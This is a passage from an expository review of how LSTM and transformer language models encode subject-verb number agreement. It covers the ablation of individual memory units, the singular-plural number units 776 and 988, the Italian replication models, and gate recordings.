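# Number-agreement units in LSTM language models and the localisation of syntax

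## Agreement, LSTM networks and what it means to localise a function

Number agreement is the matching of a verb's singular or plural form to its subject, as in *the boy greets* and *the boys greet*. A neural network that predicts text has to match the two even when many words separate them, and for a decade researchers have used agreement to study what such networks learn about grammar. Much of that work concerns the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sentence one word at a time and carries information forward in a set of memory cells. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) found that two of the 1,300 cells in one LSTM carry the number of a distant subject to its verb, and that a third appears to control when those two store and release it. Researchers now also ask whether grammatical abilities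 in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, sit in a few identifiable parts of the network or are spread over many.

### Why agreement is a test of structure

In *the boys near the car greet the guy*, the verb is plural because its subject, *boys*, is plural. The noun just before the verb, *car*, is singular but doesn't affect the verb's form. Linguists use the term attractor for a noun that stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. Attractors also make people more likely to choose the wrong verb form. Speakers wrongly continue with *is* more often after *the keys to the cabinet* than after *the keys to the cabinets*. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) used this effect to compare people with networks in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*.

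Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, gave two reasons why the rule is hard for a system that treats a sentence as a string of words. Any number of words can separate a subject from its verb, so a system that looks back over a fixed number of words will sometimes miss the subject. The words in between can also include nouns that differ in number from the subject. Which noun the verb agrees with depends on the sentence's syntactic structure, or how its words group into phrases and clauses.

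A system can appear to know that structure by using one of two shortcuts. It could copy the number of the latest noun, which works for *the boys greet* but fails whenever the latest noun is an attractor. Or it could copy the number of the first noun, which gives the right verb in *the boys near the car greet* and every other sentence of that shape. Success on these sentences therefore rules out only the latest-noun rule. Ruling out both requires pairs such as *the toys of the boy* and *the toys that the boy*, a contrast that Linzen and colleagues used. The next verb agrees with *toys* in the first phrase and with *boy* in the second, as in *the toys that the boy likes*. Copying the latest noun gives a singular verb both times and copying the first noun gives a plural verb both times, so each shortcut fails on one member of the pair.

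The first-noun rule is a serious rival explanation. In *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, Linzen and Baroni (2020) cite evidence that LSTM language models give too much weight to the first noun of a sentence, even when that noun is not the head of the subject.

Ordinary text hardly tests any of this, because most verbs come right after their subjects. Linzen and colleagues trained a network on only the common nouns of each sentence, in order. Even without verbs, prepositions or relative pronouns, it chose the wrong number for only 4.2% of verbs, but its error rate rose to 46.4% when the last intervening noun was an attractor. Lakretz and colleagues (2019) therefore relied mainly on constructed sentences, which they sorted by the numbers of the two nouns. Each condition has a two-letter label (SS, SP, PS or PP) that gives the number of the subject and then of the intervening noun, with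 S for singular and P for plural. For example, *The boys near the car* is a PS case. SP and PS sentences contain attractors, while SS and PP sentences are controls with the same length and structure.

### Scoring a language model

A language model assigns a probability to each word in its vocabulary as the next word of a text. To test agreement, researchers give it a phrase such as *the boys near the car* and compare the probabilities of *greet* and *greets*. The model is scored as correct if the right form is more probable than the wrong one, even if some other word is far more probable than both. A model that chose between the two forms at random would score 50% on average.

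A model that always preferred the plural form would also score 50% over a balanced set of sentences, with 100% on plural subjects and 0% on singular ones. A model's default number is the form it prefers when it has no usable information about the subject, and it shows up only when the conditions are scored separately. A score well below 50% in the SP or PS condition means that the attractor is leading the model to prefer the wrong verb, since random guessing would score about 50%.

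In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used a stricter score. They paired sentences that differ only in the number of the subject, and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both sentences right. Random guessing would score 25%, and a constant preference for one form would score zero. Early in their training, the Pythia models (a family of open transformers from 2023) preferred the singular verb whatever the subject, which would score about 50% under ordinary scoring but gave every model less than 2% under the paired score.

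Accuracy also doesn't measure how much more probable one form is than the other. Yao and colleagues therefore measured an agreement gap, the average logarithm of the ratio of the right form's probability to the wrong form's. The largest model they studied, pythia-1b, ended its training with a gap of 3.48. If the logarithms are natural, the right form was typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one.

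Linzen and colleagues showed in 2016 that an LSTM with only 50 units can learn agreement when trained to predict the verb's number. It erred on 0.83% of their Wikipedia test sentences, and on 17.6% of those with four attractors. A language model of the same size, trained only to predict the next word, did worse than chance on the hardest cases, and they concluded that next-word prediction is not enough. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018), using larger and better-tuned LSTMs. These were also trained only on next-word prediction, but handled attractors far better than the earlier language models.

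Their test sentences included grammatical nonsense, made by replacing each content word with a random word of the same grammatical type. This removes cues from meaning in a phrase like *dogs in the neighbourhood bark*, where a model might just have learned that dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. In Italian, the LSTMs chose the right form in 92.1% of ordinary sentences and 85.5% of nonsense ones, compared with 94.5% and 88.4% for Italian speakers. They did worst in English of the four languages tested, at 81.0% and 74.1%, though the English set had only 41 ordinary sentences and two constructions, both hard.

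Attractors remain the difficult case for transformers. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, a 2025 paper, describes a drop in performance on attractor sentences as a general finding about language models. In Yao and colleagues' tests, pythia-1b got 94.8% of sentence pairs right at the end of training, and the pairs it got wrong contained attractors.

### The English LSTM and its memory cells

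Lakretz and colleagues found their units in the English model that Gulordava and colleagues had published, without training it further on agreement. Gulordava and colleagues had trained the model on eight ninths of a 90-million-word sample of Wikipedia text. Its vocabulary consists of the 50,000 most frequent words, with a placeholder for all others. The model turns each word into a list of 650 numbers and passes it through two layers of 650 LSTM units each, numbered 1 to 650 in the first layer and 651 to 1300 in the second. It then uses the second layer's outputs to compute a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Only units in the second layer connect directly to the words that the model predicts, so that layer is a natural place to look for information about the form of the verb.

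Each unit contains a single stored value, its cell state $C_t$, which changes at every word $t$. Two equations describe the unit:

$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{C}_t$$

$$h_t = o_t \tanh(C_t)$$

The forget gate $f_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old value the cell keeps, so despite the gate's name, a value of 1 means that the cell forgets nothing. $\tilde{C}_t$ is a candidate for the new content, between −1 and 1, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the cell. The function tanh squeezes the cell state into the range from −1 to 1, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the result leaves the unit as its output $h_t$. A unit can therefore hold a value for many words without passing it to the rest of the network.

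At each word, the network computes the three gates and the candidate from the incoming activity for that word and the outputs of all units in the same layer at the previous word, so one unit can control another's memory. If unit A has a large positive weight to unit B's forget gate, B tends to keep its content as long as A's output is positive.

This example illustrates the mechanism with invented numbers. Positive values stand for a plural subject, and the cell starts at 0.30, a value left over from earlier text. The example skips the articles in *the boys near the car* for brevity.

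| Word | $f_t$ | $i_t$ | $\tilde{C}_t$ | $C_t$ | $o_t$ | $h_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boys | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| near | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| car | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.90 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

At *boys* the forget gate clears most of the 0.30 left in the cell and the input gate admits the plural candidate, giving 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.84. At *car* the candidate is strongly singular, but the input gate is almost shut and adds only 0.05 × −0.90 = −0.045. The cell stays at 0.72. The output gate opens at *car* and releases the plural signal, because the model has to predict the verb next.

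If the cell had the same gate values at *car* as at *boys*, its new value would be 0.10 × 0.81 + 0.90 × −0.90 = −0.73, and it would switch to singular. A unit that behaves like this is a short-range number unit, which stores the latest noun's number until the next noun overwrites it. A unit with the gate values in the table is a long-range number unit, like units 776 and 988 of the English model.

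Small differences in the forget gate matter over long distances. A value of 0.95 at every step leaves 60% of the content after ten words, while 0.99 leaves 90%.

A cell can easily hold a number if its gates open and shut at the right words. The cell has no information about which words those are, so another part of the network has to supply that information.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer has no cell that persists from word to word. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has a separate vector (a list of numbers), called the residual stream, for each token's position. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the components of each layer take the residual stream as input and add their output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position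 into probabilities for the next token.

The components are attention heads and feed-forward layers, also called MLPs. An attention head moves information between positions. At the position of *car*, for example, a head computes a weight for each position up to and including *car*, multiplies what it extracts from each position by that weight, and adds the sum to the residual stream at *car*. An MLP works within one position. Each of its neurons compares the residual stream with its own pattern, passes the result through a nonlinear function to get an activation, and adds a fixed output vector, multiplied by that activation, to the residual stream.

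Because the MLP treats every position separately, only attention heads can carry the number of *boys* to the position just before the verb. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states the general principle that components communicate across layers and positions only through the residual stream. In Yao and colleagues' breakdown of the agreement task, a network has to recognise and store the subject's number, transport it to the position where the prediction is made, and raise the probability of the matching verb form. An LSTM cell transports the number by holding it while the network processes the intervening words. In a transformer, different components can store and transport the number.

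The search is also larger. Pythia-1b, a small model by current standards, has 16 layers, each with 8 attention heads and 8,192 MLP neurons. Each of the 131,072 neurons has a separate activation at every token position, so saying where a transformer processes number requires naming a position as well as a component.

Ferrando and colleagues give a partial reason to expect single neurons to be meaningful. In a purely linear layer, no single coordinate is special, because one could rotate the coordinates and adjust the next layer to match without changing the model's output. The nonlinear function in an MLP acts on each neuron separately, which prevents such rotations and makes single neurons more likely to carry a meaning of their own. The gates of an LSTM also act on each cell separately, so a similar argument applies there. This argument shows only that a meaningful single unit is possible,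 and training may still spread the same information over hundreds of units.

### Three meanings of "localised"

To say that syntax is localised in a network can mean that a few units store the subject's number. It can also mean that a few units track sentence structure, and so determine when a number should be kept and when it can be discarded. Or it can mean that the units involved do nothing else.

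One of these claims can be true while another is false. If a single cell stored the number of the first noun until the next verb, storage would be completely local, but the cell would contain no syntax because it would apply the first-noun shortcut. A cell whose activity was high from the subject to the verb, whether the subject was singular or plural, would track structure without storing number. It would be useless for agreement unless it influenced a cell that did store number. Neuroscientists use the term "grandmother cells" for cells that code for one specific thing, and Lakretz and colleagues borrowed it for their two number units. Their agreement tests can show that a unit matters for agreement, but not that it matters for nothing else.

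Lakretz and colleagues distinguished three ways a network may store information, according to the fraction of active units that carry it. In local coding, one unit or a handful carry the information. In sparse coding, a small fraction of the units do, and in distributed coding many units carry it together. No agreed number separates the three. The distinction is useful because it predicts the effect of removing units. If the coding is local or sparse, removing the right few units should ruin performance, whereas if it is distributed, removing any single unit should have little effect.

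Recorded activity alone cannot show whether a network uses a particular unit to make the verb agree. In 2016, Linzen and colleagues plotted the activity of their network's 50 units. One unit followed the number of the main subject through *of the boy*, reset at *that*, and then took on the number of the embedded subject. But a unit can carry information that the rest of the network never uses. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, make the same point about probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to read a property off a network's activity. Probes yield only correlations. To find evidence of cause, researchers have to change the activity and observe what happens to the verb.

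Ablation is the simplest way to do so. The experimenter fixes a component's activity at a constant and measures the resulting loss in performance. Lakretz and colleagues used zero as the constant, while Yao and colleagues used the component's average over many sentences. The choice matters because zero may not be neutral. If a cell sits near 0 after plural subjects and near 1 after singular ones, setting it to zero marks every subject as plural instead of removing the number information, so the damage will appear only where the subject is singular.

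An activation swap replaces a component's activity with the value it has in a matched sentence whose subject has the other number. For example, the model processes *the boys near the car*, but one neuron is given the value it would have had for *the boy near the car*. Finlayson and colleagues call the resulting change in the model's preference between the singular and plural verb forms the component's indirect effect, because it measures only the part of the subject's influence that passes through that component.

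Yao and colleagues turned the two interventions into a pair of scores. Let $G_b$ be the agreement gap on the original sentences and $G_s$ the gap on their partners with the other subject number, calculated for the same two verb forms in the same order, so that a competent model has a positive $G_b$ and a negative $G_s$. Then

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G_b - G_{\text{ablated}}}{G_b} \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_b - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G_b - G_s}$$

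Suppose $G_b$ is 3 and $G_s$ is −3. If ablating a component shrinks the gap to 0.6, its necessity is 2.4 / 3, or 80%. If swapping its activity moves the gap to −1.5, its sufficiency is 4.5 / 6, or 75%. A swap that left no preference, a gap of 0, would give a sufficiency of 50%.

Both terms are slightly stronger than what the scores measure. A component with high sufficiency can reverse the verb preference while the rest of the network works normally, but it may not be able to handle agreement alone. A component with low necessity may still contribute to agreement. If two units carry the same number information to the verb, ablating either one may change very little, and only ablating both would reveal what they do. Neither score measures whether a component has other functions. Testing for those would require ablating the component and measuring the model's predictions on text that does not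 involve agreement.

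## Switching off one unit at a time

In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues tested whether a few units of the English LSTM carried the subject's number by ablating each of its 1,300 units in turn. They set one unit to zero, ran the model through their agreement tests, and restored the unit before moving on to the next.

### Two units out of 1,300

The tests used seven sentence templates. In the simplest, the verb directly follows its subject. Three others put one, two or three words between subject and verb, none of them nouns. The last three separate subject and verb with a prepositional phrase such as *near Pat* or *near the car*, and one of these adds an adverb after the phrase. Lakretz and colleagues filled the templates at random from small pools of words, including 20 nouns and 15 verbs, and generated 600 sentences for each condition. They left out relative clauses because these contain a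 second verb that must agree with its own subject. They also tested the model on the natural sentences that Linzen and colleagues had collected from Wikipedia.

The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the model assigned a higher probability to the right verb form than to the wrong one. A dash means the score fell by less than 10%, if at all.

| Template | Example | Condition | All units | Without 776 | Without 988 |
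|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | the boy greets | S | 100 | – | – |
| | | P | 100 | – | – |
| Adv | the boy probably greets | S | 100 | – | – |
| | | P | 99.6 | – | – |
| 2Adv | the boy most probably greets | S | 99.9 | – | – |
| | | P | 99.3 | – | – |
| CoAdv | the boy openly and deliberately greets | S | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
| | | P | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| NamePP | the boy near Pat greets | SS | 99.3 | – | – |
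| | | PS | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| NounPP | the boy near the car greets | SS | 99.2 | – | – |
| | | SP | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| | | PS | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| | | PP | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| NounPPAdv | the boy near the car kindly greets | SS | 99.5 | – | – |
| | | SP | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| | | PS | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| | | PP | 99.8 | – | – |
| Natural text | (mixed) | (mixed) | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

In the SP condition of NounPP, removing unit 988 cuts accuracy from 87.2% to 54.2%, which is close to chance. Removing unit 776 has a similar effect on plural subjects, cutting accuracy from 92.0% to 48.0%. No other removal consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on sentences with attractors. With 600 sentences per condition, scores vary randomly by only about two percentage points, so random variation does not explain losses this large, even after a search through 1,300 units.

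Removing unit 776 greatly reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 did so only when it was singular. This pattern is stronger evidence than the size of the losses that the units encode number. If removing a unit had damaged word prediction in general, accuracy would have dropped for both numbers and for short sentences too. Lakretz and colleagues therefore call 776 the plural unit and 988 the singular unit.

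When at most two words separated the subject and verb, ablating either unit lowered accuracy by less than 10%. Accuracy fell by 17 to 20 points when they were separated by *openly and deliberately*, a phrase without any noun, so distance seems to matter as well as attractors. Yet adding an adverb after *near the car* moves the verb farther from its subject and makes plural subjects easier. Without unit 776, the model got 63.7% of PS sentences right with the adverb and 48.0% without it. The adverb did not help singular subjects in this way when unit 988 was ablated, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

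### Why natural text showed only one of the units

On the natural sentences, removing unit 776 lowered the model's score by 18.6 points, while removing unit 988, the singular unit, lowered it by less than 10%. The drop for 988 may be smaller because the unit matters in fewer conditions, rather than because it is unimportant outside constructed examples. In NounPP, removing 988 sharply lowered the score in the SP condition but not in SS, whereas removing 776 lowered it in both PS and PP.

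A unit can be essential in one condition and still barely affect average accuracy. If a test set contained the four NounPP conditions in equal shares, and we ignore the losses too small for the table, removing 776 would lower overall accuracy by about 16 points (a quarter of 44.0 plus a quarter of 20.7). Removing 988 would lower it by about 8 points (a quarter of 33.0), which the table would show as a dash. Lakretz and colleagues give only an average for the natural sentences, so the real mix of conditions may be different.

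Researchers who had tested only natural text would have found one number unit instead of two, and might have inferred that the model stores only plurals. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that an ablation experiment needs carefully constructed sentences, with each condition scored separately. However, a handful of templates filled from small pools of words covers very little of English. The natural sentences confirm that the model also relies on unit 776 in text that nobody designed to be difficult.

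### Twenty Italian models

Lakretz and colleagues mention in their 2019 paper that the key findings also held for English models with other random starting weights and settings, but their unit-by-unit results are for one network. In their later study of nested sentences, they repeated the experiment on 20 Italian LSTMs. One was the Italian model published by Gulordava and colleagues. Lakretz's group trained the other 19 on the same 80 million words of Wikipedia with the same settings, varying only the random starting weights. The test sentences followed the NounPP template, as in *il ragazzo accanto alla donna conosce* ("the boy next to the woman knows").

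Removing units one at a time revealed at least one that stood out in every model. But no single removal brought any of the 20 models down to chance, as removing unit 776 or 988 had in English. Removing unit 815, the most important in the published Italian model, lowered accuracy from 94% to 75% in the PS condition and from 98% to 95% in the SP condition. The three-point loss in SP lies 30 standard deviations from the average effect because removing almost any other unit changes nothing, so a unit can be an extreme statistical outlier without mattering much to the task.

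Three other units had significant effects in the PS condition, and one of them also had an effect in SP. The same number of units stood out when Lakretz and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to the correct form instead of counting correct answers. Agreement therefore seemed to depend on several units, and the obvious next step was to remove them together.

For this they used top-*k* ablation. They ranked all 1,300 units by the damage caused by removing each one alone, then removed the first unit, the first two, and so on up to the first ten. In the PS condition, every model fell to chance with fewer than four units removed. Average accuracy over the 20 models reached chance at *k* = 2, which is less than 0.2% of the units, and then kept falling to around 10%.

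The Italian results therefore confirm that long-range agreement depends on very few units, but they don't show that each of these units is indispensable. In the terms of Lakretz and colleagues (2019), the English model is close to local coding, with one critical unit for singular and one for plural, while the Italian models are better described as sparse.

The units also encode number in different ways. The English model has one unit for singular and another for plural. Italian unit 815 encodes both, taking a positive value for plural subjects and a negative value for singular ones. Of the 20 Italian models, 19 had a top-ranked unit that carried number over a long distance, and 7 of those units used this two-way coding. So training the same architecture on the same text can produce either arrangement.

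Removing unit 815 lowered accuracy by 19 points for plural subjects but only 3 for singular ones. Setting a two-way unit like this one to zero puts it between its singular and plural values, so we might expect similar drops for both. Some other part of the model must still have been producing the singular verb.

### What a score below chance reveals

With enough units removed, the Italian models chose the singular verb in about nine out of ten PS sentences. This is far more often than guessing would produce, so something was biasing them towards the singular.

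The singular attractor is one possible cause, because it is the latest noun and other units still encode its number. But if it were the whole explanation, a plural attractor should have biased the models just as strongly towards the plural verb in SP sentences. Accuracy stayed significantly higher in SP than in PS however many units were missing, and the difference appeared in all 20 models. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the models default to the singular and that the few long-range units mainly signal a plural. This also explains why agreement with singular subjects survived the loss of unit 815, since the default gives the right verb for them.

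Their experiment on gender supports this reading. Italian adjectives agree with the subject in gender, as in *il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso* ("the boy next to the woman is short"), where *basso* is masculine to match *ragazzo*. The researchers tested masculine subjects with feminine attractors and the reverse, and repeated both kinds of ablation on all 20 models. Removing one unit sharply reduced accuracy, and removing three reduced it to an average of 56% for masculine subjects and 52% for feminine ones. The top gender unit in the published model was unit 1100, so the model uses different units for gender and number.

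In both gender conditions, accuracy ended up close to chance but not below it, even though these sentences also had attractors and the models had lost the units that carried the subject's gender. Removing the most important units therefore does not automatically push accuracy below chance. The Italian models have a default number but no comparable default gender.

A default could also reduce how much a model has to store. If the model predicts a singular verb unless something signals a plural, it needs only a unit that responds to plural subjects. That would fit the one-way plural units that Lakretz and colleagues found in some Italian models, but saving storage can't fully explain the default, because the models with two-way units had it too.

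The reason the default is singular is less clear. All 20 models had the same default despite different random starting weights, so the cause must be something they shared, such as the Italian text or the training settings. Lakretz and colleagues didn't test a cause. They note that people also treat singular and plural unequally, making more agreement errors after a plural attractor, but leave open whether the two biases are related.

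Judging by word frequency, English should have the opposite default. The plural form *greet* is also the infinitive and the form that follows *I* and *you*, and many English verb forms like it are also nouns. The Italian plural form isn't shared in this way. In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues suggested that the English model defaults to the more frequent form when it is uncertain, which would explain why the intact model did better on PS sentences than on SP ones.

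Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, examined the activity inside the same English model on the same sentences and found that only part of the model favours the plural. They used contextual decomposition, which separates the activity that comes from a chosen source from all other activity in the network, then calculates which verb the model would prefer based on that source alone. One source they chose was the set of constants that the network adds inside its gates and cell updates at every word, whatever the sentence.

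From these constants alone, the model would almost always choose a singular verb, getting 98.8% of SP sentences in the NounPP template right and none of the PS sentences. Without their contribution, the preference reverses, and the subject's number gives the right verb in every PS sentence but in only 60.5% of SP sentences. The default inside the LSTM layers is therefore singular, even though the plural verbs in the test were more than five times as frequent in the training text as the singular ones. The higher frequency of plural verbs is reflected in the output layer instead, where the constants favour plural verbs on average.

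The exact percentages depend on how the method divides credit between interacting terms. In an earlier version of the calculation, leaving out the gate constants reduced accuracy on singular subjects in the NounPP template to about 15%. The direction of the default was the same in both versions, and Jumelet and colleagues found similar results in a second English language model.

The ablation table also suggests that the English model doesn't simply default to plural. Without unit 776, accuracy on PP sentences falls to 78.3%, although both nouns before the verb are plural, while removing unit 988 hardly changes accuracy on SS sentences. A plural default would have kept accuracy high on PP sentences and lowered it on SS sentences. But the singular default is clearly weaker than in Italian. Without unit 988, accuracy on SP sentences falls close to chance, whereas the published Italian model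 still gets 95% of them right without unit 815. The opposing bias in the output layer may partly explain this, and may also be why the English model needs a unit for singular subjects at all.

Jumelet and colleagues concluded that the default class does not directly follow frequency in the training text. The default does match frequency in the same English model's choice of pronoun, where it defaults to *he* over *she* and *he* is nearly four times as frequent.

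Recent work on transformers has found a singular default in English as well. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) trained an auxiliary network to break the activity of Pythia-70m, a small language model, into thousands of separate features. When they removed the features linked to plural number from the subject noun, the model produced singular verbs. The singular features had less influence on the verb. Two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, gave similar results. Solinsky and Pakhomov describe this as a privative code, in which the model marks plurals and treats unmarked nouns as singular.

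### Other recurrent networks

*Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?* (Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues, 2021) reports one more ablation study of this kind, on an LSTM that learned an artificial language. The researchers wrote a grammar with words that behave like nouns, verbs and adjectives, in which one subject-verb pair can sit inside another. They trained networks on a million words of this language, then removed one LSTM's units one at a time. They looked for removals that brought accuracy to 55% or less, scoring each verb separately.

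Removing unit 23 had this effect on the outer verbs of several kinds of nested sentence, but only when the verb's subject was singular. Removing any other single unit, or unit 23 itself, did not have this effect on the innermost verb, which is closest to its subject. Similarly, in the English model, long dependencies relied on one unit, while short ones survived the loss of any single unit. This result is weaker evidence of sparse coding, though, because none of the networks in the study had more than 32 units in a layer, and one important unit among a few dozen is much less surprising than two among 1,300.

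The study also included simple recurrent networks, which have no gates, and gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have gates but use the same value for storage and output. Lakretz and colleagues measured how accurately these networks handled agreement, but removed single units only from the LSTM.

Searches of the preprint literature found no experiment that switched off units one at a time to test number agreement in a GRU or in the newer recurrent language models Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM. *Revenge of the Fallen?* (2024) does compare Mamba and RWKV with transformers, but on how well they predict measures of human language comprehension. It likens the way Mamba filters its input to the gates of an LSTM or a GRU, so a similar specialisation in Mamba would be plausible.

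This gap matters because the leading explanation for the number units depends on the gates. In the Italian study, Lakretz and colleagues speculate that gates make a network more likely to store simple features in single cells, since each gate acts directly on only one cell. They warn that networks with other kinds of units might develop a different mechanism. Removing units from a network without gates and from a GRU, both trained on the same text as the LSTM, would test this directly.

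### What removing one unit can miss

If removing a unit ruins agreement with plural subjects but doesn't affect agreement with singular ones, the intact model must have relied on that unit in some way. The experiment doesn't show what the unit contributes. It might store the subject's number itself or help another cell store it. The size of the drop in accuracy may also depend on fixing the unit's activation at zero rather than at some other constant.

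Removing one unit at a time can also miss information that several units carry redundantly. In the English model, no single removal had much effect on *the boy greets* or *the boy probably greets*, although the model needs the subject's number to get those sentences right. Lakretz and colleagues suspected that many units carried the number over short distances and could stand in for one another. They identified ten such units in the second layer and removed them all at once. Accuracy on the easy sentences fell significantly more than it did in 1,000 trials that each removed ten randomly chosen units (p < 0.01). The random trials were needed because removing any ten units might do some harm.

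Top-*k* ablation detects some of these joint effects. In the Italian models, for example, accuracy fell to chance when two units were removed but not when one was. But the method groups units by ranking their individual effects, so two units that fully compensate for each other's loss both rank near the bottom and never reach the top ten. The only way to be sure of finding such pairs is to test all 844,350 pairs of the 1,300 units, and there are more than 365 million groups of three. Lakretz and colleagues instead found the ten short-range units by examining the units' activity and their connections to the verbs.

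## Recording the units: how number is stored, and where else it is found

Ablation showed that the English model relies on units 776 and 988 when a noun stands between the subject and the verb, but it did not show what the two units do. To find out, Lakretz and colleagues recorded the gates and cell states of both units at every word of their NounPP sentences and averaged the recordings within each condition. The averages closely follow the scheme a single LSTM cell would need to carry a number past an attractor.

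### One sentence, word by word

Unit 988 handles singular subjects. The sentence *the boy near the cars greets* has a singular subject, *boy*, and a plural attractor, *cars*. At *boy*, the unit's forget gate is low and its input gate lets in a candidate value for singular. The cell state becomes negative, which in this unit represents a singular subject.

The forget gate stays close to 1 from *near* until the verb. The input gate has closed by the time the model reaches *cars*, so the plural noun hardly changes the cell state. The output gate opens at *cars*, just before the verb.

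If the subject is plural, as in *the boys near the car greet*, the input gate of unit 988 stays shut at the subject and the cell takes in very little. Unit 776 does the opposite, with an input gate that opens at *boys* and stays shut at *boy*. This explains why removing either unit harmed agreement with subjects of only one number. It also suggests that zero was not a neutral value for the ablations. Unit 988 is normally nearly empty after a plural subject, and zeroing it after *boy* leaves both number units empty, which would rarely happen in the intact model.

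The recordings depart from the ideal scheme at one word, *near*, which comes just after the subject. The input gate is lower there than at *boy* but not fully shut. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this delay helps with compound nouns. In *the boy scouts greet*, the verb agrees with *scouts*, so a cell whose input gate shut fully right after *boy* would store the wrong number. Leaving the gate partly open for one more word allows a correction, and does little harm after a simple noun because the next word is unlikely to be another noun. A simple test of this idea would be to record whether the gate opens fully at *scouts*.

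The delay may also strengthen the stored value. The candidate always lies between −1 and 1, so if the forget gate erased the previous cell state at *boy*, that word alone could not bring the new state below −1. The average state of unit 988 just before the verb is below −1, so some of its content must have entered at another word, possibly *near*.

The top-ranked units of the Italian models work in much the same way. In 19 of the 20 networks, Lakretz and colleagues found an input gate that opens at the subject and then closes until the verb, and a forget gate that stays high in between. The input gate opens only for plural subjects in units that encode only plurals, and for all subjects in units that encode both numbers. Unit 1100, the gender unit of the published Italian model, also holds its value past an attractor, and that value is positive for feminine subjects and negative for masculine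 ones.

These recordings come from constructed sentences. In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) measured how long the units of the same English model retain earlier context in ordinary prose, without looking for number or any other specific content. They took 77 long sentences containing *, and* from a translation of *Anna Karenina* and replaced the part before *, and* with random fragments from elsewhere in the novel. Since the part after it stayed the same, any difference in a unit's activity there had to come from the earlier context. A unit's timescale is the number of words it takes for that difference to fall by half.

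Units 776 and 988 had timescales of only about three words. They ranked 129th among the 635 measurable second-layer units. About 70% of the units had timescales below three words, and about 13% had timescales above seven.

A number unit has to hold its content only until the verb, and in ordinary text most verbs come soon after their subjects. A timescale of three words seems short for units that carry number over long distances, but it fits a cell that empties and refills with each new subject. More than a hundred other units hold context for longer, so long memory alone doesn't make a unit a number unit. Chien and colleagues note that the function of almost all the units with long timescales is unknown.

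### From the cell to the verb

A stored number can affect the verb only through the unit's connections to the output layer. To score a verb form, the model multiplies each second-layer unit's output by a weight specific to that form and adds up the results. Each unit therefore shifts the choice between *greets* and *greet* by its output times the difference between its weights for the two forms.

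Suppose, using invented numbers, unit 988 has a cell state of −1.5 just before the verb and an output gate of 0.9. Its output is 0.9 × tanh(−1.5), or about −0.81. If its weights are −0.5 for *greets* and 0.5 for *greet*, it adds −0.81 × (−0.5 − 0.5) = 0.81 to the score of *greets* relative to *greet*, which more than doubles the odds of the singular form.

Lakretz and colleagues plotted the weights from unit 988 to all the verbs in their test sentences and found that the weights to singular forms were clearly separate from those to plural forms. The signs of these weights match the unit's values, which are negative for singular subjects. Unit 776 takes negative values for plural subjects, and its weights have the opposite signs. Units 651 and 1300, which the researchers picked arbitrarily for comparison, showed no such separation, and neither did unit 1150, which appears to control the gates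 of the number units. The weights provide evidence separate from ablation because training fixes them, so they don't depend on which sentences the researchers chose to test.

A large output weight has little effect if the unit's output is near zero when the model predicts the verb. For the published Italian model, Lakretz and colleagues therefore took the ten units whose removal had done the most damage in the PS condition and multiplied each unit's output weights by its average output just before the verb. Only the top four strongly separated singular from plural verbs, and these are also the four whose individual removal had a significant effect. Across all 20 models, the average strength of this influence declined steadily with the unit's rank.

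Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the two English number units also inhibit each other, which would give the output layer a clear signal for one number instead of a mixture. Each unit has positive weights to the other's input and forget gates. Because both units are active in the negative direction, these weights make the other's gates close. Closing the forget gate erases what the cell holds, and closing the input gate keeps new content out. When unit 988 holds a singular number, it should therefore help keep unit 776 empty, and vice versa.

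That conclusion rests on the signs and sizes of the weights, which are stronger evidence that 776 inhibits 988 than that 988 inhibits 776. The weights from 776 to the gates of 988 are positive and lie more than three standard deviations from the average. The weights in the other direction are also positive, but less extreme. Because connections carry a unit's output and not its cell state, either unit can strongly inhibit the other only while its own output gate is open.

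### Number in the rest of the network

The model still gets agreement right in short sentences when either unit is removed, so the number must also reach the verb by another route. Lakretz and colleagues looked for this route by training a linear classifier to predict the subject's number from the cell states of the other 1,298 units. They trained it only on activity at the subject and tested it at every word.

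*Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* (King and Dehaene, 2014) describes this method for recordings of brain activity. A classifier trained at one moment works at another only if a similar pattern of activity is still present or has returned. The test therefore measures how long a particular code lasts, so a classifier can fail even though the information is still there in another form.

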